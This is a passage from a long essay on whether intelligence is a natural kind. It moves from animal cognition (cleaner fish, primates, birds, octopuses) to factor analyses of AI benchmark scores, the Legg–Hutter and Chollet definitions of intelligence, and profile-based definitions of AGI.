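Experience probably explains much of the fish's success. Only one of seven young cleaners learned the original task, and young cleaners meet far fewer visitors than adults do. The adults also seemed to treat the plates as clients. When a plate came back, they touched it the way cleaners touch a client to make it stay. Salwiczek and colleagues doubt that the fish used sophisticated reasoning, and think their advantage came from noticing what mattered.

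The comparison wasn't entirely fair to the primates. The researchers tested the adult fish first and set the limit at 100 trials because all of them had succeeded within it. The fish came from the wild, whereas the primates were born in captivity and rarely had to catch food before it got away. The apes became so frustrated that they hit the trays and often refused to take part, which may explain why they did badly on the reversal, a type of task apes are usually good at. After the researchers changed the procedure, all the capuchins and three of the orangutans learned the original task, and seven of the eight capuchins then learned the reversal about as quickly as the fish.

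The experiment shows that a fish can learn the rule faster than primates when the task resembles the fish's daily life, not that primates cannot learn it. There is reason to doubt that this result justifies ranking cleaner fish above chimpanzees or expecting them to do well at other tasks. *No Evidence for General Intelligence in a Fish* (2021) tested cleaner wrasse on tasks unrelated to cleaning and found that fish that did well on one were not generally better at the others.

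### Similar abilities in different brains

Several kinds of bird match primates on tests of causal reasoning and waiting for a better reward. Ravens seem to plan ahead by saving tools for later, although some researchers interpret those experiments differently. Yet the last common ancestor of crows and apes lived more than 300 million years ago, and birds lack the six-layered cortex that mammals use for such tasks. Our last common ancestor with octopuses lived even earlier and was probably something like a simple worm. Octopuses can open jars and find their way through mazes, although most of their neurons are in their arms. The evidence on octopuses is thinner because it comes mostly from single tasks.

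Biologists use the term convergent evolution when separate lineages evolve similar traits independently, as birds and bats did with wings. Convergent evolution of intelligence is a problem for anyone who thinks the essence of intelligence is a particular piece of biological machinery. If that essence were the mammalian cortex, a crow could not be intelligent whatever it did. An essentialist could avoid this problem by looking for a more abstract property, such as a way of processing information that very different brains could share, but nobody has yet identified one that all these animals have and less intelligent ones lack.

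Coelho Mollo, in *Intelligent Behaviour*, describes intelligence in terms of behaviour alone, leaving aside the machinery behind it. A system is intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough, general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive. It acts appropriately in a variety of circumstances, adjusts when they change, pursues goals and learns from experience. A digger wasp falls short on flexibility. If interrupted while measuring a hole for its larva, it has to restart the whole sequence. The chess computer Deep Blue falls short on generality because it could only play chess. Adult cleaner fish do well on the other three features, but the evidence that their behaviour is general is weak.

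Ned Block objected to behavioural definitions by imagining a machine that responds sensibly to every possible input by looking up the response in an enormous table. It would behave just like a person, but Block thought it clearly had no intelligence. Coelho Mollo answers that the laws of nature rule out such a machine, and that a working description can still be useful if it fails in contrived cases. This is a reasonable answer for scientists deciding which animals to study. But the description doesn't explain why the four features occur together, and Coelho Mollo takes no position on whether intelligence is a natural kind. The description therefore gives us little reason to expect that an animal with some of the features will have the rest.

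The philosopher Cameron Buckner tries to supply that reason with a cluster theory of cognition. Psychologists look for certain signs that an animal is doing more than forming simple associations, such as adjusting to context, learning abstract relations and suppressing a habitual response. Buckner treats cognition as a cluster kind made up of such signs, which very different brains could produce. The theory can be tested because it predicts that an octopus that shows several of the signs should also have others that nobody has yet looked for.

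However, different mechanisms may hold the cluster together in different animals. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* notes that nobody knows whether the same mechanisms link test scores across species. For instance, other animals may rely more on association, while people look for rules. Such differences can matter even when the scores are equal. Bräuer and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats and people learned to sort images into categories. When a simple rule separated the categories, they did equally well on new examples. When the sorting required combining several features, the rats did better, apparently because they judged by overall similarity while the people kept looking for a rule.

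## The general factor in AI benchmark scores

Researchers look for a general factor among AI systems by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. They make a table with a row for every model and a column for every benchmark, then calculate how closely the columns correlate. Psychologists use the same calculation to extract g, but their tests and test-takers are quite different.

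Models don't get tired, so a benchmark can contain thousands of questions, and luck has little effect on the score of such a long test. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, points out that psychologists usually start by defining an ability and explaining how it leads people to the right answers, whereas benchmark developers tend to collect many questions and hope to cover the whole skill. A benchmark score can therefore be very precise even if no one knows exactly what it measures.

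The models are not a random sample from any population either. Newer models build on older ones, and many are variants of one another. Unlike people who take intelligence tests, models can also be redesigned between tests by developers who know which tests they will face.

### The first studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The correlations between tasks averaged 0.56, and three factors explained 82% of the variance. Burnell and colleagues interpreted these factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). The statistical fit was poor, as expected with 29 models, though a second method gave much the same factors. The factors correlated with one another, so a general factor could still underlie them.

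The study found that models with instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions, tended to reason better (a correlation of 0.44) and to predict text worse (−0.50). One of the smallest models, GPT-3-ada, and a tuned model of the same size had almost equal reasoning scores, −0.57 and −0.54, on a scale where one unit is roughly a standard deviation. At predicting text, GPT-3-ada scored −0.51 and the tuned model scored −4.00. If a single property drove every ability, it would be odd for two models to differ so much in one ability and so little in another. But this is only one pair of small, old models, and tuning deliberately moves a model away from the goal of predicting text.

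In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported a stronger pattern in 591 models and 12 tests. The correlations averaged 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with 40–60% in people. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that they concluded the models showed achievement rather than intelligence, because the factor resembled crystallised knowledge and they found little evidence of fluid reasoning. The comparison with people also overstates the models' general factor, because the models' tests contained less measurement error and most came from a single large exam, MMLU, so they had more in common than the parts of a good intelligence test.

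### Larger and later samples

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used scores that the testing company Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026 for twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools over many steps. Ninety-six model configurations, each a model running at a particular setting, had scores on all twelve.

Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. A standard check, which keeps only factors larger than random data would produce, kept one. Zhu still extracted three factors to see how dominant the first was, and it accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared. The figure rose to 90.2% when Zhu kept only one row for each of the 89 distinct models.

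Zhu then hid one of the four work benchmarks at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. This small improvement reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, although those fitted less well. Three factors also did better at predicting the other eight benchmarks, which suggests that the whole set contains some structure that a single number doesn't capture. The improvement is therefore not evidence of a separate ability for paid work. Even with three factors, the predictions were typically wrong by 0.43 of a standard deviation.

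*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the total variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Those scores also came from Artificial Analysis, so the two studies support each other less than they would if their data were independent.

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks, among them long-document comprehension, instruction following and graduate-level reasoning. This seems to contradict the findings above, but it is compatible with a strong general factor, because the number of factors depends heavily on the method. Maimon and colleagues relied partly on Kaiser's rule, which keeps any factor that explains more variance than a single test contributes and is lenient in small samples. If 60 models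 took 44 unrelated tests, chance alone would produce many factors that passed this rule, the largest explaining about three tests' worth of variance. They also required the factors to be uncorrelated, which tends to spread a general factor over several narrower ones, as seems to have happened in Hopkins's chimpanzee data. They don't claim that eight is the only correct number.

### Has the factor weakened?

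Krakauer looked for changes over time across 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, using tests of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming. Between March 2023 and March 2024, when companies were mostly building larger versions of similar models, the first component explained 92% of the variance in scores. It explained 80% over the next six months and 64% after September 2024. By then companies had introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and Krakauer suggests that models were becoming more specialised.

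The last figure is very weak evidence, because only four models from that period had complete scores. If four models took four unrelated tests, the first component would still explain about 60% of the variance on average. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small for a statistical test. An earlier fall, from 92% to 77% on a set of five benchmarks, is based on seven models in each period. Saturation may explain some of that fall. As models approach full marks on a test, their scores bunch together, and the test correlates less with others even if the underlying abilities remain correlated. Zhu's larger and later sample has one dominant factor, though on different benchmarks.

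Krakauer also removed the general component. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and Krakauer takes this to mean that models gain some skills at the expense of others. However, most of this negative correlation results from the method. When all five tests have nearly equal weight, as they did here, removing the general component amounts to comparing each model with its own average. No model can be above its own average on every test, so the remaining correlations have to average about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, whether or not there is any trade-off. The positive correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated 0.59 with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic still correlated 0.53 with programming.

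### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A strong first factor makes it reasonable to summarise models with a single number, as Epoch AI does with its general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The difficulty is that no benchmark suits every model, since the old ones are too easy for new models and the new ones too hard for old models. Anson Ho and colleagues published a way round this in 2025, which Zhu describes as stitching 38 benchmarks and 179 models onto one scale. They supposed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

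score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores.

This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks, one easy and one hard. An old model scores 73% on the easy benchmark, which puts it 1 point above that benchmark's difficulty. A newer model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one, which puts it 2 points above the first and 1 point below the second. The newest model scores 73% on the hard benchmark, 1 point above its difficulty. The newer model is therefore 1 point ahead of the old one and 2 points behind the newest, so the newest is 3 points ahead of the old one.

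The index's units are arbitrary, so a score of 160 does not mean a model is twice as capable as one that scores 80. GPT-6 Astra narrowly led Claude Fable 5.1 on this index.

Because the formula gives each model only one value of C, the index can't show whether one dimension is enough. A model that is very good at programming and poor at mathematics would get a C in between. Its programming scores would be higher than the formula predicts and its mathematics scores lower, so finding specialised models requires checking these prediction errors as well as the index.

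### Why the scores might rise together

One possible cause is model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 4,395 models and 19 sets of questions, mostly puzzles about logic and language. The average correlation between scores on different sets was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 when Kearns subtracted from each model's score the score expected from its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside it. In an ordinary factor analysis of the original scores, a dominant factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and model size accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor.

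Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size, and supports this with a statistical model in which size influences the abilities. That model had three factors, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, instead of one dominant factor. But Kearns had also transformed the scores to allow for the way they level off at the top and bottom of a test. When size was left out, the transformed scores gave almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. So the transformation, rather than the inclusion of size, replaced the dominant factor with three.

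General ability in AI models could be real even if the general factor is linked to model size, because size could be part of what gives a model general ability. Similarly, older children do better than younger ones on most tests, so adjusting for age lowers the correlations between tests, but children may still have a general ability that grows with age.

Companies rarely publish the size of their newest models, so Zhu and Krakauer adjusted for release date instead. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for 50.5% of the variation in the first factor.

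| Study | Adjusted for | What was measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Number of parameters | Average correlation between tests | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of total variance | 90% | 77% |

Zhu's fall of 14.9 points is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5. Adjusting for release date is also crude, because it removes the real progress that came from better data and training methods in newer models. Still, much of the pattern remains in all three studies, so general progress over time can't be the whole explanation.

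Shared training data is another possible explanation. Most models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. The text they all share can't make them differ, but a model trained on more or better text will probably learn more law, medicine and history at the same time, because the internet contains all three. If questions from several benchmarks leak into one model's training data, its scores on all of them may also rise together.

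Many models on public leaderboards are also adapted versions of the same few base models. They are therefore not independent cases, and a thousand of them may provide much less information than a thousand unrelated models would. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* accounts for this by treating the base model as a common cause, in data on more than 1,500 models and six benchmarks. It reports a chain in which general problem-solving improves instruction following, which improves mathematical reasoning. If that is right, some abilities do help others, but the paper infers the direction of the chain from a statistical analysis of existing scores, not from experiments that changed one ability at a time.

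Scores may also correlate because developers improve everything at once. A company with more money can buy more computing power and hire more specialists in mathematics, programming and science, and it has a reason to do well on every benchmark that customers look at. Suppose differences in overall effort account for three-quarters of the variance on each test, and the rest is specific to the test. Every pair of tests will then correlate 0.75, even if no skill inside any model helps another. Unlike the other explanations, this one implies that the correlations could weaken as soon as companies decided to compete on different things.

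Finally, the result depends on which benchmarks researchers include. Most are written tests, and Zhu left out the only one that used images because too few models had taken it. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models an image version of Raven's matrices, a pattern-completion test. Scores on it correlated only 0.09 with the models' average on eleven standard benchmarks. With ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.57 and 0.68, so the two may still be related, but the result does show that studies of written tests provide little evidence about visual reasoning. When Haznitrama and colleagues averaged all their tests, which also covered searching and card sorting, the correlation with the standard benchmarks was 0.86.

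### A factor across models and a faculty inside one

Even a perfect general factor would not show that each model contains a single faculty of intelligence. Suppose a company sells an office software package with a translator, a chess program and a spelling checker, all written separately, and improves each of them every year. In a test of the last ten versions, newer versions would score higher on every task, and one factor would explain nearly all the variance. Yet the three programs have nothing in common except the company that sells them, and deleting the chess program would not affect the spelling checker.

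AI models are more integrated than that, since one network usually performs all the tasks. But the factor analysis would look the same either way because, as with the human copies, it describes differences between test-takers. The studies of AI models establish that a general factor summarizes the scores, but they leave open whether a common cause explains it.

Tests that vary the task but keep the model the same are more revealing. In one of Haznitrama and colleagues' tasks, a model has to find tokens hidden in a set of boxes, with a complete record of its earlier moves. GPT-5 scored 0.631 when it received the boxes as images and 0.989 when it also received a written description. The description contained no new information, and people did about equally well in both formats. The stronger models seldom chose boxes that didn't exist and mostly made mistakes such as reopening a box they had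 already found empty, so it seems that they could read the images but were worse at using the information without a written description.

AI has the advantage that researchers can intervene on it directly. They could train a model on one skill and see which others improve, or disable part of its network and see which skills get worse. Kearns recommends the second kind of experiment and draws no causal conclusions from leaderboard scores alone.

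### What each account of kinds can claim

An essentialist needs a property that all generally capable models share and that explains their abilities. Size is the most obvious candidate in these data, but it explains ability poorly. In Burnell and colleagues' sample, BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, had a reasoning score of −0.01, while an InstructGPT model with 175 billion scored 3.58. Some other essence could exist, such as a way of processing information, but factor analysis can't identify it.

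The cluster account fits better. The abilities clearly tend to occur together, and this has several plausible causes. Some of these, such as company budgets and the choice of training data, lie outside the models, which Boyd's account allows. These outside causes do make the cluster fragile, because companies can change their plans much faster than a species' surroundings usually change. Slater's version requires the abilities to keep predicting one another when training methods change. Krakauer's comparison of periods comes closest to testing this, but it includes too few models to settle the matter.

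Those who think there are many real groupings can cite Maimon and colleagues, who found quite different skill profiles in two models with almost identical user ratings (1322 and 1316). Someone who needs contracts summarised may have good reason to group models differently from someone who needs physics problems solved. A conventionalist can add that people chose the benchmarks and decided how to weight them. But stipulation alone can't explain why the average of eleven benchmarks accounts for 77% of the variation in a twelfth.

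If general ability is a natural quantity, different sets of tests should rank models in the same order. Given the high correlations, they probably do so fairly well across the whole range from weak models to strong ones. Among the leaders, the order can depend on the tests, as it did with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. That might only mean that the tests are too coarse to separate models of similar ability. To find out, researchers could repeat the study of the Dutch seamen with AI models, extracting a general factor from each of several separate sets of benchmarks and checking whether the factors match. At least one set should consist of tasks that developers have not been training for.

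## Defining AGI as one quantity

Some researchers define intelligence as a single quantity that a person, a fish and a computer program could all have to different degrees. AGI would then be a system with enough of it. This definition would be very useful for setting thresholds if the quantity measured one underlying property, as temperature does, and much less useful if it combined separate abilities, as a decathlon score does.

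### Legg and Hutter's formula

The best-known attempt comes from Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected experts' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence score and π is the agent, defined as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum includes every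 environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit of complexity. Legg and Hutter needed weights because infinitely many environments can't all count equally in a finite total. They favoured simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers and gives 58. Agents that make the simpler guess score higher on Legg and Hutter's measure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

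Suppose there are only two environments. A takes 3 bits to describe and B takes 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent 1 gets 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, so its overall score is 0.9 × 1/8 + 0.1 × 1/32, or about 0.116. Agent 2 does well in B.

| | Reward in A | Reward in B | Score with A at 1/8 and B at 1/32 | Score with the weights swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
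| Agent 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.066 | 0.122 |

With the original weights agent 1 is clearly more intelligent, and with the weights swapped agent 2 is. Neither agent has changed.

The formula gives sensible results in easy cases. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude program that remembers which actions led to reward, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it gets a little reward in almost every environment. But no program can calculate K exactly, so any practical test has to approximate the measure. Legg and Veness (2011) attempt this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

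Another problem, raised in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), is that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments that take 100 bits or fewer to describe, even though almost all environments take more. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe can add at most 2^(−1000) to the total, and a realistic laboratory or computer network would surely take far more bits. The score may therefore not work as a warning, because a system could learn to do something dangerous in such a setting without visibly changing its score, unless it also got better at simple tasks.

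### How much the reference machine matters

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Chess takes one line in a language with a built-in chess command and many lines in a language without one. Legg and Hutter call the idealised computer that runs the chosen language the reference machine. Any such machine can simulate any other by using a translation program, so switching machines changes an environment's complexity by at most the length of that program.

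That fixed difference matters here because every bit doubles or halves a weight, although it would be harmless for many purposes in mathematics. A change of two bits in each environment is enough to swap the weights in the example above, and translators are usually much longer than two bits. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a new reference machine could reorder agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent systems as long as people chose between simple machines.

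Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be. They examined AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run and that gets the highest possible score when it and the measure use the same reference machine. They designed an environment in which AIXI's first action ends all future reward, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. They then chose a different reference machine for the measure, one that gives this environment nearly all the weight. If the environment gets 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99.

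The same method can make almost any agent score as highly intelligent. For an agent that does nothing, the environment gives normal rewards while the agent stays idle and permanently stops giving them once it acts. If a machine gives this environment enough weight, doing nothing scores as very nearly the most intelligent policy. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

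Excluding such perverse machines on principle, and not just because nobody would choose them, requires a definition of a natural machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find one by imagining machines that imitate one another at random, with shorter translators more likely, and looking for a stable long-run share for each machine. No stable distribution exists. Another idea is to require short translators to and from some ordinary machine, but this assumes that we already know which machine is the ordinary one. It also would not exclude every perverse machine. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a machine that keeps AIXI idle whenever AIXI's expected reward exceeds 1% of the maximum can imitate the ordinary machine with a seven-bit translator. The translator in the other direction can also be short, because "do nothing" is a simple rule.

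These are worst cases, and weights based on two everyday programming languages might well rank real AI systems in nearly the same order. But the mathematics does not show that any one set of weights is correct.

### Chollet's definition and the ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, argued in 2019 that skill is a poor sign of intelligence because developers can produce it with enough training data or programming. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. If two systems both win 90% of their hands at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 practice hands and the other after 20 million, they are equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent by this definition.

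ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, applies this idea to AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In ARC-AGI-2, a system has to work out the rule behind an unfamiliar grid puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the foundation's yearly contest rose from 24.03% to 91.25%, and that four teams passed 85%. In the separate contest for ARC-AGI-3, which uses interactive games without instructions, the best entry scored 72.56%.

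The leading companies' models do even better with a favourable set-up. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. It described each game as a set of logical rules and planned its moves in a shorthand it had made up.

Results depend a lot on the set-up, as with GPT-6 Astra's two scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game where no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress its long history of moves.

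If efficiency means the number of moves a player needs, the best systems now learn these games at least as efficiently as people. But that count leaves out everything that came before the first move. A model has already trained on far more text than anyone could read, while a person has years of experience with objects and games, and a brain that evolution shaped. Including this background requires deciding how much of it to count for each of them. Depending on that decision, the model could look more efficient than people or far less efficient, even if neither played any differently.

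A high score on these games doesn't yet predict that a model can do the other things people can, since GPT-6.2 Astra still fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own staff. ARC Prize's definition allows for this because it requires efficiency at any human skill, and the foundation presents its tests as measures of the remaining gap. The definition therefore depends on the range of tasks people can learn, which comes from human biology and history. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* adds that Chollet's formal measure, like Legg and Hutter's, relies on program length and so has the same reference machine problem.

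### Is anything general at all?

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, said in an interview that there was no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people seem general to themselves only because they can't imagine most of the problems they can't solve. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but said the human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

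LeCun replied that the dispute was largely about words, and offered a calculation. Suppose the optic nerve carries a million on-or-off signals, and a visual task assigns a yes or no to every possible pattern of them. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) such tasks. If a brain has 10^14 connections and each takes 32 bits to describe, there are at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different brains, so brains can perform only a vanishingly small share of the tasks.

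The arithmetic is right, but it counts every task equally. Nearly all of those tasks are random lists of yes-or-no answers that nobody would ever want to learn, so being unable to learn them is hardly a limitation. Hassabis's argument has the opposite weakness. An old home computer with enough extra memory can also compute anything computable, so generality in that sense doesn't separate a person from a very limited machine. We want to know how efficiently a system learns the tasks that actually come up.

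LeCun's conclusion resembles the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. For example, a learner might see the first two digits of a three-digit binary sequence and have to predict the third. There are eight such sequences. For each opening pair, one sequence ends in 0 and one in 1, so any fixed rule, such as "repeat the last digit" or "never repeat the last digit", is right in exactly four of the eight cases.

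The tie disappears once some sequences are more common than others. If 000 and 111 each occur a quarter of the time, and the other six share the remaining half equally, the repeating rule is right two-thirds of the time and its opposite only one-third. Legg and Hutter likewise reply that the theorems don't apply to their measure because it does not weight all environments equally.

*The Relativity of AGI* concludes more broadly that a system is general only relative to a stated range of tasks, with stated weights and resources. Its basic proof is that any system that does well on one task and badly on another will pass a test made up entirely of the first and fail a test made up entirely of the second. The paper also proves that a system's average score under the least favourable weighting equals its score on its worst task. A system that scored 0.95 on 99 tasks and 0 on the hundredth would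 therefore get 0. Requiring a high average under every possible weighting means requiring that the system never do badly at any task, a standard no person could meet.

The paper's claim that arbitrarily small changes in the range of tasks can make a system stop being an AGI is too strong. Suppose the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks and a system fails on 1%. Even if all the added weight goes to a task the system fails, about 4% of the total weight has to move before the system no longer qualifies. That change is modest but not arbitrarily small, and a system with a wider margin could withstand a larger one.

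A better reply is that real-world tasks have structure. Objects mostly stay where people leave them, and similar causes tend to have similar effects. A learner that exploits such regularities can do well at a huge variety of real tasks, even if it would do badly in a universe without them. *The Relativity of AGI* leaves room for this reply, since it allows definitions that cover only a structured set of task distributions. The reply is enough to defend the idea of generality against the no-free-lunch theorems, but the world's regularities don't determine the weights, such as how much laboratory work should count compared with bookkeeping.

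### The argument from versatility

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares cite human achievements as evidence of general intelligence. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of AI, they point out that a peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can descend miles into the sea, but people have gone faster and deeper in machines they designed. They argue that evolution can't have given our ancestors special instincts for building aircraft or submarines, since our ancestors never had to build anything much more complicated than a spear. They conclude that the ability must come from a capacity to learn about things people were not born understanding.

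Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this capacity with two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to the shops and to work, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way anywhere and could even help design another town's streets. Yudkowsky and Soares think some kinds of learning, like Beth's, can be reused for very different problems.

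This is good evidence against the idea that human minds contain only separate instincts for separate ancestral problems, but weaker evidence for a single property. No one person could build a submarine from nothing, so building one also depends on language, teaching, tools and centuries of accumulated knowledge. Several abilities working together, such as memory, planning and imitation, might explain it as well as one general ability would. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality, and that they can't quantify environments and challenges in a way that would make their description exact.

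### An essence or a choice of weights

Legg and Hutter wanted their definition to capture the essence of intelligence, but their score is a weighted total of a system's results, so it can't be what causes those results. For example, in Leike and Hutter's version of the measure, rewards in the distant future count for very little. A program that looks up AIXI's early moves in a vast table and then repeats one action forever can therefore score almost as highly as AIXI, even though the two share no relevant internal structure. Legg and Hutter don't mind this, because they care only about how well a system performs.

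Chollet's definition comes closer to identifying a cause, since a system that learns efficiently will tend to acquire many skills. But it doesn't explain what makes a system learn efficiently, and the mechanisms might differ between people and AI models. The versatility argument also leaves versatility unexplained. So none of these proposals identifies an essence, and the two that offer a measure also depend on which tasks and experience someone chooses to count.

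That choice matters less when one system is better at everything. In the earlier example, agent 1 leads only if environment A gets more than four-sevenths of the total weight. A third agent that earned 0.95 in both environments would beat the other two under any weights. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent can have such an advantage across all computable environments, because for any two agents that behave differently, some environment rewards the first and punishes the second. An agent can have such an advantage across the tasks people care about, and the strong correlations between benchmarks suggest that this is common when one model is much stronger than another. People who disagree about the weights could then still agree about which model is more capable, but not when the models are as closely matched as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

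## Defining AGI by a profile of human abilities

A capability profile lists a system's score on each of several abilities instead of combining the scores into one total. Some researchers define AGI by such a profile, using the abilities that psychologists measure in people. This avoids one difficulty with Legg and Hutter's formula, which requires weighting every possible environment. But someone still has to decide which human abilities count, and whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

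### Ten domains at 10% each

The most detailed scoring scheme is in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines AGI as a system that thinks at least as flexibly and as well as an educated adult. It starts from human psychology because people are the only existing example of general intelligence.

Their list comes from CHC theory's hierarchy of human abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones and formed ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system that earns all 100 is an AGI.

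| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues divide each domain's points among narrower abilities. In reasoning, for example, induction gets 4 points, deduction 2, working out what other people believe 2, planning 1, and inferring an unstated rule from feedback 1. They describe the tasks and give examples, but deliberately don't supply a fixed set of questions. Evaluators can therefore use the best tests available, though two evaluators may give the same model different scores.

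These results are now old. The website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain lists no later model, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the 2025 figures in November 2026. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later added a note to the article saying that newer models had increased confidence in this forecast.

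Even with every domain weighted equally at 10%, the result depends on how many domains there are. CHC theory treats long-term storage and retrieval as one broad ability, but Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two, which together make up 20% of the total score. If they had combined the two and weighted the resulting nine domains equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from CHC theory, but its measure of generality gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability and half to the average of four kinds of reasoning, so a perfect reasoner with no sensorimotor ability would score 50%.

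*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that borrowing a theory AI researchers can't revise has some advantage, because it makes the threshold harder for them to move, but that they still choose the weights, the rule for combining scores and the conditions for testing memory. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They call their weights one of many possible configurations and warn that the total can mislead. A system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, so they recommend reporting the whole profile. They also compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which is hard to reconcile with adding up the scores.

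A low AGI score doesn't guarantee safety either. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an AI able to create pandemic pathogens or run cyberattacks on power grids could arrive before AGI.

### Comparing a system with a sample of people

In 2023, Google DeepMind proposed a scale called Levels of AGI, which grades a system's performance separately from its breadth. A system is "competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult, "expert" at the 90th percentile and "virtuoso" at the 99th. Each grade has a narrow and a general version, so a chess program can be superhuman without being general. The scale does not specify which tasks a general system has to do.

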